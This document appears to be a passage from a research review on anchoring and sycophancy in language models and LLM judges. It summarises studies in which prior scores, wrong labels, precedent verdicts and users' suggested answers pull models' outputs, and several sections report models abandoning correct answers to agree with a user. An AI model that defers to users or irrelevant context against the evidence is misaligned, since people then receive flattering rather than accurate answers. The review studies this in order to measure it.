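### Random numbers and reliable sources

Jhang's comparison of a random-number generator with a reliable source did separate them. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan on October 22, 2026, before the main data collection, which continued into November. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b, and the much smaller open-weight Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off.

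Each of the 50 main questions had five versions. One gave no number, and the other four gave a high or low number from one of the two sources. The versions with a number from the random source also asked whether the quantity was higher or lower than that number, as in the two-step procedure. Every version went into a fresh conversation.

Jhang took 30 of the 50 questions from the two-step part of SynAnchors, and found 24 of that part's 60 questions unsuitable. Nineteen had no factual answer because they asked about such things as personal preferences, bargaining or compensation. Three were ambiguous about the quantity or its units, and two had a doubtful "true" value. Researchers can still measure a shift without a true value, but nearly a third of the two-step questions in Huang and colleagues' results have no correct answer from which an anchor could draw the model away.

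Qwen3-8B is the clearest failure in Jhang's results. When it gave a single direct answer, its average index for numbers from the random generator was about 0.946. The high anchors were 2.25 times the low ones, so on Jhang's logarithmic scale this index means that the model's answers after high anchors were typically 2.15 times its answers after low ones. The model came close to repeating the numbers even though it was told in the prompt that they came from an unrelated generator. Under the weighting rule, a judge would answer this way if they believed that the generator's typical error was less than a quarter of their own.

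The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, which corresponds to answers about 3 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had a small average index, and formal tests found no significant pull from random numbers in either model. Jhang points out that this does not prove the numbers had no effect. The study's preset threshold for an important effect was an index of 0.10.

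The strongest models were harder to test because they could already answer the questions. Before the main experiment, Jhang ran ten trial questions and applied a preset check for this problem. GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the check, so Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for them and kept only descriptive results. GPT-6.1 Sol's average index for random numbers was small, but it would be small for any model that can already answer the questions, whether or not the word "random" affects its response.

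The same problem affects the comparison between sources, since a model that has learned the true value has good reason to ignore both. Jhang reports that the models did not respond uniformly to the two sources, and the study does not show whether the newest models can tell a useful number from a useless one when they need it.

Six of the ten trial questions came from SynAnchors, whose makers had selected questions that models of the time could not answer. If newer models shift their estimates less on the same questions, that may be because they have learned the answers, and they could still shift just as much on questions that are new to them. Researchers comparing generations of models will have to replace or recheck the questions each time.

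Like Jhang, Borjigin and colleagues separate useful anchors from useless ones. Their benchmark, AnchorBench, which appeared at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, distinguishes plausible from irrelevant anchors and introduces them through several parts of the prompt. Jhang calls it the earlier work most relevant to the design of Jhang's own study.

### Prices and negotiations

Questions about prices often have no single correct answer, and a negotiator can set an anchor deliberately. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices with each other and instructed the sellers to use anchoring as a tactic. Using an objective and a subjective measure of the outcomes, they found that the tactic influenced models much as it influences people. Reasoning models were less affected, according to Jhang's summary of the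 study.

It's hard to say how much of this influence was a mistake. A seller's opening price is a tactic, but it also carries some information about what the seller might accept and perhaps about what the item is worth. A sensible buyer would consider it but discount it because the seller wants a high price, and would discount it further if they knew the seller had been told to anchor. To show that a model had discounted too little, an experiment would need to know the item's value or the seller's lowest price.

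*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a simpler pricing test, ran five models through one scenario 20 times in each of two anchoring conditions. The anchoring index was 13.12 percent for GPT-4o and 5.67 percent for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same price every time in both conditions. The study concludes that anchoring affects only some models, but a single scenario is weak evidence for that. When a model gives the same answer all 20 times, the repetitions add almost no information about how it would respond to other products or prices. SynAnchors suggests that an anchor can shift a model's answer on one question but not on another.

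### How far knowledge explains the pull

Bose's experiment is the best evidence that knowledge matters, because the same model went from no anchoring to almost complete anchoring when only the familiarity of the quantity changed. Jhang's figure of 0.039 for the same model on factual questions fits this well. The small indices of the strong models that knew the answers also fit, but they are weaker evidence because those models differ from Qwen3-8B in many ways besides knowledge.

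A model's resistance to an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) draws on Owusu and Feldman's finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong and give way to it when they are right but unsure. It concludes that anchoring is "not simply a factual-knowledge failure" and depends on how strongly the model favours its current answers. The weighting rule implies the same, because the *u* in the formula is the judge's own uncertainty, which can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong. In Bose's experiment, knowledge and confidence went together, because the model was presumably confident about the facts it knew and had no basis for confidence about things that did not exist.

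Uncertainty explains why Qwen3-8B had no firm answer of its own, but not why a number described as coming from a random generator influenced its estimate. A model that took this description into account would have made a rough guess based on similar quantities, and the guess would have been the same after high and low anchors. Either Qwen3-8B did not connect the word "random" with how much weight to give the number, or a number in the prompt makes similar numbers more probable in the reply regardless of its description.

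The slot-machine results point in the same direction. The irrelevant number shifted GPT-4o's replies on a few questions and some smaller models' replies on a third or more. Not knowing the answers can explain why the models' replies varied, but not why they depended on the slot machine's number.

An irrelevant number can shift a model's estimate even when the model could calculate the answer. In a small pilot, Jhang gave GPT-4o-mini problems about the combined rate in two groups, which can be solved by arithmetic, along with a high or low irrelevant number. When the model gave five weighted estimates on the usual percentage scale, the result averaged 3.27 percentage points higher with the high number than with the low one. Each condition had only four problems, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The model also often got such problems wrong, so it may have been unsure of the answers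 even though it could in principle have calculated them.

It would be more informative to combine the two designs by asking about an invented quantity and attributing the anchor to a random-number generator. Bose interprets anchoring on invented quantities as sensible use of the only available signal, but that explanation would no longer apply because the prompt would contain no signal. If a model's index fell from about 1 to about 0 when the anchor was labelled random, the model would be using anchors as evidence and correctly discounting uninformative ones, whereas an index that stayed near 1 would mean it was copying. The design would also work on the strongest models, since no model can have learned the price of a newly invented commodity.

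## Earlier scores and verdicts given to a model that judges

Unlike a random number, an earlier judge's score concerns the text that the model has to assess. It may be good evidence, or it may be out of date or wrong. Experiments show that LLM judges react to such scores, usually by marking the text down when the earlier score was low. It is less clear whether they anchor on the number or simply become stricter with work that someone has already rejected. Labels give clearer evidence of anchoring, because a wrong label makes that particular error more common.

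### How an old score reaches a new judgement

In a revision loop, where failed drafts are revised and judged again, the old score can stay in the prompt because the whole exchange is one conversation or because the software stores the score with the draft. *LLM-REVal* (2025) ran such a loop on scientific papers, with language models as reviewers. After one revision, the average score of rejected papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for those written by a model and from 5.66 to 6.02 for those written by people. Because the papers changed between rounds, the rise cannot show what effect an old score has, which would require keeping the text fixed.

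A judge can also be given information about earlier scores by accident. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used LLM judges to score models' descriptions of short clips and compared the scores with human averages from an older study. An audit found that the judges' prompt included an expected range for each clip, such as 4 to 5, taken from those same averages. This anchored the judges upward and made the comparison partly circular.

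A third route is a chain of models, in which one model labels an item and passes both the item and the label to the next. A judge may also see a whole discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a model revise its answer after reading responses from six invented peers. Six judges then rated the same revised answer twice, once on its own and once with the peers' responses in view. Showing the peers' responses changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different judges. Applying the same correction to every judge would therefore make some of them worse.

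### The same text with and without a prior score

The main experiment on prior scores, by Kapetanovic and colleagues, used 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be "competent but not exceptional". The judges scored them from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.

The control prompt contained only the task, the text, and the scoring guide. A second version added a note that the text was a revision. A third version added the same note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a random prior score below 4. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only failing scores because accepted work would not be reviewed again in the workflow they were imitating.

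Eight models scored every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperature settings. This produced 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 attempts. The table compares the third version of the prompt with the control condition.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
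| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, so size alone does not explain which models were affected. The number of texts limits the precision of these results far more than the number of scores does. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the 95 percent interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the fall varied so much from text to text. Averaged across models, scores fell by only 0.05 for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three categories.

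A small change in scores can have a large effect on decisions when many scores lie just above the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by 0.07, and its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as much, but its acceptance rate fell by less than Gemma's.

Some of these falls could have occurred because a text that scores close to 5, the top of the scale, has little room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3 and 4.5 in the control condition. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a fall of 0.23, so the limit at 5 cannot explain all of the falls.

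A bigger limitation is that every prior score was a failing one, while most of the texts would be expected to score between 3 and 5. A judge that marked down all resubmitted work, whatever its prior score, would therefore produce much the same table as a judge whose scores moved toward the prior score.

### Whether the value of the old score matters

To separate these explanations, Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1's probabilities for the first digit of its score. They used one piece of creative writing on which the effect was strong, with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. In the control condition, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With a prior score in the prompt, "4" rose to 1.000 and "5" fell to zero after rounding. The result was almost identical for all four prior scores.

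If the judge were pulled toward the earlier score, a 1.0 should lower its own score more than a 3.9 does. A similar drop for both fits better with an inference about the text's history. If only failed work comes back, a failing score next to the words "This is a revision" means that someone rejected an earlier draft, whether the score is 1.0 or 3.9. The revision note alone lowered GPT-4.1's average on this text from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full block of metadata lowered it to 4.36. The inference has some basis, because writers who fail once may well fail again, but the judge can read the new draft, where the writer may already have fixed the earlier problems.

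The same study contains evidence against a purely flat response. On a summary about relativity, which Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test countermeasures, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for every extra point of prior score. A straight line with that slope gives a score of about 3.4 after a prior of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a prior of 3.9. The score in the control condition was 4.25. On this text, then, a very low prior did most of the damage and a near-pass did almost none, which looks much more like ordinary anchoring. (Neither a warning to disregard the metadata nor a chain-of-thought prompt reduced the average fall on this text.)

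The probe could also have missed some movement, because it covered only the first digit and an average of 4.36 implies that GPT-4.1 also wrote decimals. In the same probe on three Llama models, only the smallest shifted appreciably, and by much less than GPT-4.1.

Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they lack a matched control, in which the same block of metadata would contain an irrelevant number instead of the prior score. If a document number of 2.7 lowered scores as much as a prior score of 2.7, the cause would be the block itself or the presence of any number. Testing prior scores above the pass mark would be just as informative. After a prior score of 4.9, a judge that moves toward the number should give a mediocre text a higher score, whereas a judge that distrusts any previously judged text should still mark it down.

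### Wrong labels on real messages

Labels make the direction of a shift easier to see, because a model that follows a wrong label must make the same error. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama 3 8B had got 222 wrong and 219 right.

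When GPT-4.1 re-examined the 222 errors, it corrected 21.6 percent without metadata and 11.3 percent with the old wrong label in the prompt. The label also raised the share of messages on which the model repeated the old error from 65.8 to 81.5 percent. The revision note alone made almost no difference, with 23.0 percent corrected, so general suspicion of resubmitted work seems a poor explanation for the label's effect.

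Kapetanovic and colleagues took the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, picked one of the two wrong labels at random for each, and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had been right on 167 of these messages when it was shown no label. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167, or 10.2 percent. Its accuracy on all 219 messages fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

These errors do not show that GPT-4.1 was wrong to use the labels at all. Without metadata, it classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, or 49 percent, compared with 50 percent for the old classifier. A judge who knew this would have given the classifier's real labels about as much weight as their own reading. With those real labels, GPT-4.1 would have lost 23 of its 48 corrections in the first group. In the second group, correct labels might have fixed some of the 52 messages it got wrong alone,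 and 23 fixes would have offset the loss. The experiment supplied only wrong labels, so the net effect is unknown.

Showing a model an earlier label can be part of a procedure that improves accuracy. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models classify 1,881 remarks by mathematics tutors as praise, hints, prompts and so on. A model then received each label along with the definitions and either kept or revised it. Agreement with human-checked labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.32 to 0.64 when models checked their own labels and to 0.44 when they checked another model's, although some pairs of models did worse than the first model alone.

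The instructions probably matter. Ahtisham and colleagues asked the model to check the label against definitions, while Kapetanovic and colleagues left it in the prompt as background. But Ahtisham and colleagues did not have a model label the remarks a second time without seeing the first label, so the gain may come from the second look alone. The label may then have had no effect or even reduced the gain.

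### Verdicts on other items

A judge can also see earlier verdicts on other items. To save money, developers often send many items through one conversation, so the model sees ten earlier verdicts when it judges the eleventh item. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this with 12 models and yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges.

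Verdicts shifted by 11 percentage points on average after mostly "no" answers, 5 points after mostly "yes" answers, and 10 points after an even mixture. Five earlier exchanges had as much effect as fifty. The standardised effect was more than twice as large for items on which the model had been unsure in a fresh conversation as for items on which it had always given the same answer. The weighting rule for estimates would predict this pattern.

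The direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit describes it as a general push toward "no", but under the paper's formula, the signs of all three averages mean fewer "no" answers. In the two small models whose token probabilities Temkit measured, "yes" also became more probable after both kinds of one-sided history. If all histories move verdicts the same way, the cause is the presence of earlier items rather than a pull toward the verdicts on them.

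Earlier items can also push later judgements in the opposite direction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had models rate how relevant passages were to a search query. The same moderately relevant passages generally received lower ratings after a run of highly relevant passages than after a run of irrelevant ones. Llama 2 70B was an exception in longer batches, and in the longest it rated them slightly higher after the highly relevant passages. The earlier passages and their ratings appeared together in these batches, so Chen and colleagues could not tell which caused the effect.

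In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of past verdicts from the effect of the past cases' facts. They simulated a refund desk that retrieves three similar past cases and shows them to the model along with the written policy. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, after an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees refunds only within 14 days and under 2 hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in none of six tries when the records showed that the company had denied the three past cases, and in all six when the records showed that it had approved them.

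Yao and colleagues used 65 requests under nine real policies and varied the past cases' recorded decisions independently of their facts. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with details changed so that each case clearly deserved approval or denial. The table gives the percentage of requests that DeepSeek approved. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1 percent.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts favour approval | Facts favour denial |
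|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Deny | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, past cases that deserved approval led to 26 points fewer approvals than past cases that deserved denial, presumably because a request with 3 hours of play looks weaker beside three requests with less than 2. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points. The two effects did not cancel out. Even with every past decision recorded correctly, DeepSeek approved fewer requests than with no past cases, whether the cases were approvals (44.1 percent) or denials (28.7 percent).

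The facts may have lowered approval for a good reason if the comparison revealed a real weakness in the request. Yao and colleagues tested this on 39 of the requests, using the consensus of three human annotators. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would have approved and by 23.3 points on those they would have denied. A useful correction would have mainly affected the second group.

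The recorded decisions had much less effect when the past cases were near-copies of some other request under the same policy. Their effect fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, while the effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 to 22.3. Giving more weight to the decision on a nearly identical case is reasonable, especially where the policy leaves room for discretion, but it also means that a wrong decision in the record does the most harm when retrieval finds a close match. All these figures come from requests that DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. On 72 requests outside that selection, most of which it had always decided the same way, the recorded decisions on another request's near-copies moved approval by only 4 points.

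Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each past case again and replace the stored decision with its own. They flipped a quarter of the stored decisions at random. Without the check, the flipped records moved new decisions 18 points toward the flipped outcome. After the check, the shift was between −2 and 6 points, depending on the checking model and method. But the checking models made errors of their own, and the check missed its goal on the measure that Yao and colleagues had chosen in advance.

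### Scored examples supplied on purpose

Some developers add a scored example to the prompt to illustrate the scale for the judge. Lail and Markham tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), using 1,753 questions with four candidate answers each. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored every candidate from 1 to 10. It got a question right only if it scored the best answer above the other three, so a tie for the top score counted as an error.

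GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7 percent of the questions when it was shown no example. Showing it a scored answer to a different question raised this to between 72.4 and 73.8 percent, and a bad answer helped slightly more than a good one. These gains are small, since the baseline has a margin of error of about 2 points. An example from an unrelated category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so the benefit seems to come from more consistent use of the scale, not from information about the subject.

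Averaging eight scores for each candidate reduced the variation in the judge's scores far more than adding an example did. Averaging alone raised accuracy to 81.5 percent, and adding an example as well gave between 81.0 and 81.7 percent. Lail and Markham conclude that both methods reduce random variation, and that the example adds little once the scores are averaged.

Their test could not detect a shift that affected every score equally. They scored all four candidate answers to a question with the same example in view, so an example that lowered every score by a point would leave the ranking unchanged. Such a shift wouldn't matter when choosing the best of four answers, but it would matter a great deal in a system with a fixed pass mark. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the study in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added one example of a 4-point answer while evaluating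 a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated answers change.

Li and colleagues gave five judges a reference answer to the question being marked, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. When the reference had full marks, even the most stable judges often changed their scores. Between 35 and 49 percent of scores differed from those given without a reference, depending on the judge and dataset. But the full-mark reference also brought the scores closest to human ones, so counting changed scores alone would have made the most useful reference look like a serious source of bias.

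A full-mark reference helps because it shows what a good answer looks like, which a bare score of 2.7 does not. Guerra and colleagues found a similar benefit from showing judges the correct answer to a question. The judges then rated 97.5 percent of answers known to be right as a 4 or 5, compared with 73.3 percent when they relied on their own knowledge.

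## A user's suggested answer and the model's own first answer

Users often say what they think the answer is when they ask a question. This is a single opinion, known to come from the person the model is there to help. The model's own earlier answer is also a single opinion, but models treat it differently from anyone else's.

### A suggestion from the user

The simplest test adds a wrong suggestion to a question, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure." Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran this test on five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and later experiments still use their wording. They also found that people tend to rate a response more highly when it agrees with them, as do the programs that predict human ratings during training. The usual explanation of sycophancy is therefore that training models for approval teaches them to agree.

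Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation overstates the user's role. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then added one sentence favouring a tempting wrong option and attributing that option to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

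The user's opinion drew models toward the wrong option more often than a friend's opinion did, but professors, textbooks and tools had a much larger effect. Most models followed a tool's result almost as often when the user merely reported it as when it came directly from the tool. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's, which is the opposite of what sycophancy alone would produce.

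Shapira and colleagues also told models that an independent source had been right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so even a source with 20 percent accuracy is informative. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine options, its answer favours the option it names over any other by 2.25 to 1. With 90 percent accuracy, the ratio is 81 to 1. Suppose a judge is 90 percent sure of one option and spreads the remaining 10 percent evenly over the rest. If the 90 percent source names a different option, the judge should then consider the two options equally probable. Following that source can therefore be reasonable even when it is wrong, but the 20 percent source should not change a confident answer.

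Users can also give reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) followed each problem with "My take: In my opinion the right answer is", a wrong answer, and one of three kinds of justification. The most damaging kind was a wrong solution that another model had produced for the same problem. It reduced average performance by 34 percent relative to no suggestion, compared with 11 and 7 percent for the other two. A worked solution is a better reason to reconsider than a bare opinion, but these solutions contained errors that the model could have found, so adopting their answers is easier to call a mistake.

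### Opinions and bare challenges

A user can also object without proposing an answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared such objections with suggested answers in eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They replayed a question and the model's answer to it, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. A control condition without the user's line let them subtract the changes that happened without any pressure. The study included about 760,000 replays.

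In one set of questions, the models judged 240 short moral stories "wrong" or "acceptable". In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 found this acceptable in all 21 preliminary attempts and again in the control condition, but switched to "wrong" when the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of remark added to the rate of switching in four of the models.

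| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | Mild challenge with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, a model's rank under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to its rank under challenges (average correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini would look like the most sycophantic of these four models in one test and one of the least sycophantic in the other. Huang and Zhang do not treat the moral stories' consensus labels as the truth, so these figures measure only how much the models' answers moved, not their accuracy.

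Huang and Zhang therefore also gave six models an arithmetic task, in which a small program updates two counters over many rounds and the model must say whether one of them ends above a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points under the opposing opinion and 65 under the mild challenge. This may be because the remarks often led it to work through the problem. Only 15 percent of its replies contained visible calculations in the control condition, compared with 70 to 91 percent under four of the six politely worded remarks. Of the replies with calculations, 85 to 94 percent reached the right answer.

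Under the opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. It switched in 98 percent of the replies that showed no calculations. It appears to have deferred to the user. Sonnet 4.6 redid the sum rather than deferring or treating the opinion as evidence about the counters. A user's objection can therefore improve an answer even when it contains no information, which is one reason to compare its effect with that of a plain request to double-check, as Hu and Qu did.

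Other studies also find that the first answer's correctness matters. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models gave way more often when their first answer was wrong, though they also abandoned some right answers. A sound judge would also give way more often on wrong answers if it was less confident in them. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao were more likely to abandon a right answer when the user stated a wrong belief than when the user stated a correct one. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek than for the other two. If the user's remarks had only made the models less sure, correct and wrong beliefs would have led them to abandon right answers equally often.

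### Advice from someone who has looked into the case

Jhang's study compared random anchors with reliable ones, and it includes a similar comparison for advice. Jhang used 32 everyday decisions between two options and asked for the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. Some prompts described one option as the status quo or as a preselected default, and said that this had been decided at random. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option. Jhang measured each effect as the probability given to an option when it had the label or recommendation, minus its probability when the other option had it.

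The adviser's recommendation shifted the probability by more than 5 percentage points in all six configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several effects of random labels were small, and none of the planned tests confirmed that the labels had an effect. This suggests that the models treated a recommendation somewhat differently from an arbitrary label, though the labels may still have had an effect.

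The effect of the advice isn't evidence of bias. Suppose a judge has no view of their own, and the adviser is right with probability *a*. The judge should give an option probability *a* if the adviser recommends it and 1 − *a* if the adviser recommends the other one:

justified effect of advice = *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time would justify a shift of 60 points, and one who is right 52.5 percent of the time would justify a shift of 5. Jhang included the advice to check that the method could detect an influence, so a low threshold made sense. But the prompt did not state the adviser's accuracy, so even a very large shift could be reasonable. The advice affected gpt-oss-120b and Gemini less when they gave five weighted estimates, but for the same reason it is unclear whether this was an improvement.

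### Attachment to a visible first answer

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B overreacted to opposing advice about the latitude of cities. They also tested the effect of showing the model its own first answer. Their second prompt either showed that answer or replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with the answer, opposed it, or was blank. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under every combination of answer visibility, advice type, and the adviser's stated accuracy.

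Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 percent of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma changed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

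Simple copying does not explain why the model tends to keep a first answer it can see. In a separate task, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong number. It changed 74.5 percent of these planted errors but only 8.8 percent of its genuine answers. The tendency to keep a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2 percent of visible answers and 31.3 percent of hidden ones.

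*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar ownership effect in six open-weight models, which were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Kumaran and colleagues explain models' attachment to their own answers as a drive for consistency. A less psychological possibility is that models have learned from ordinary text that speakers seldom contradict what they just said.

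On the moral stories, the frontier models that Huang and Zhang tested also repeated an earlier answer more often than they would have by answering afresh, even with no pressure from the user. When the models faced an opposing opinion, an earlier answer that included an explanation in the model's own words reduced switching by only 3.1 points on average compared with a bare verdict.

Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made first answers to the counter problems, and the model was more likely to keep an answer under pressure if it included a full calculation. Pressure increased switching away from a right answer by 17 to 32 points when the answer gave only the final value and verdict, but by 4 to 6 points when it included every step. When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 was also more likely to keep a wrong answer if it came with a full calculation that had an error in one step. The model still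 corrected many of these errors, and the effect on right answers was not clear on a fresh set of problems.

### Stubbornness and overreaction together

A model can be biased toward its own first answer and also change it too easily when given opposing advice, because the two tendencies come from different parts of the prompt. When the first answer is visible, the model becomes more confident in it, while opposing advice lowers that confidence too much. Whether the model keeps its answer depends on which effect is larger.

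Gemma's switches show the size of the overreaction. With two options, a sound judge should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the judge's confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched half the time at a confidence of 77 percent if the opposing adviser was 50 percent accurate. For advisers with 60 and 70 percent accuracy, the figures were 92 and 96 percent. The first case is the clearest error, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin. (Gemma also changed some hidden answers when the advice was blank, so the adviser did not cause every switch.)

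The next table compares final confidence in the first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule prescribes. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means too much confidence.

| Model | Answer visible, no advice | Answer hidden, opposing advice | Answer visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | +14 | −31 | −25 |

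In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors nearly cancel when both are present, so the model would look well calibrated if only that condition were tested. It is badly wrong in each of the other two conditions. In GPT-4o, the overreaction dominates. Under opposing advice, the model gave up 83.8 percent of its answers when they were visible, nearly as many as the 87.9 percent when they were hidden. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

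### The order of turns and the tone of earlier ones

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) either showed a model two conflicting responses side by side, or let the model answer first and had the user reply with the other response. Models accepted the second response more often when it came as the user's rebuttal. Attachment to a first answer would have the opposite effect, since only the rebuttal version includes an answer that the model has already given. Something about the rebuttal must have outweighed any such attachment, perhaps that it came from the user, that it was an objection, or that it came last.

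Shapira and colleagues also presented wrong suggestions both in the first message and in a follow-up that began "Are you sure?" Results for the two versions correlated only moderately (0.49) when the question and the suggested answer were the same. A model's resistance to a suggestion in the question therefore only partly predicts its resistance later in the conversation.

A model's earlier answers to other questions can also affect its answer to a new one. Temkit's experiment presented earlier verdicts as the model's own before giving it a new item. In 15.3 percent of the comparisons, the most common verdict on the new item differed from the most common verdict in a fresh conversation. Some of these differences would probably also occur between two sets of fresh conversations, especially for borderline items.

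Temkit's follow-up tests used two small models and code-review questions. Five mostly negative exchanges had about the same effect whether they came at the beginning or end of a 50-turn conversation or were scattered through it. To test whether the conversation's length was responsible, Temkit replaced a balanced history of 50 verdicts with factual questions, such as the capital of France. The shift fell from 30 to 5 percentage points in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier judgements rather than the amount of text.

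Temkit also had models judge a series of items in one conversation, ordered from clearly good to clearly bad. It reports that "no" answers rose from 7 to 100 percent over the series, but with that ordering, a judge unaffected by earlier turns would have shown much the same rise.

### Telling deference from updating

Deferring to a user can be reasonable, because users often know more than the model about their own symptoms, employer or code, and someone who volunteers an answer usually has some reason for it. A model that ignored users' suggestions would be less useful. But it is hard to find evidence that a model agreed for the wrong reason.

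Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both conditions, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect in each. To check that the models had understood the difference, the same prompt included a second task in which the best choice depended on who would receive the reply. The result is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader. It is weaker evidence against training for approval as the original cause, because a model could have learned a habit of agreeing that persists whoever reads the answer.

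A suggested answer influences the model more when it is the user's own than when the user attributes it to a friend. This difference looks more like deference, but it could also arise because a user who writes "I believe the answer is C" endorses C, while one who writes that a friend picked C may be asking because they doubt it.

*BASIL* (2025) measures a model's probabilities before and after it receives new information, then compares the later probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the earlier ones. This tests whether the model updated consistently, even when the right answer is unknown, but not whether its starting probabilities were sensible.

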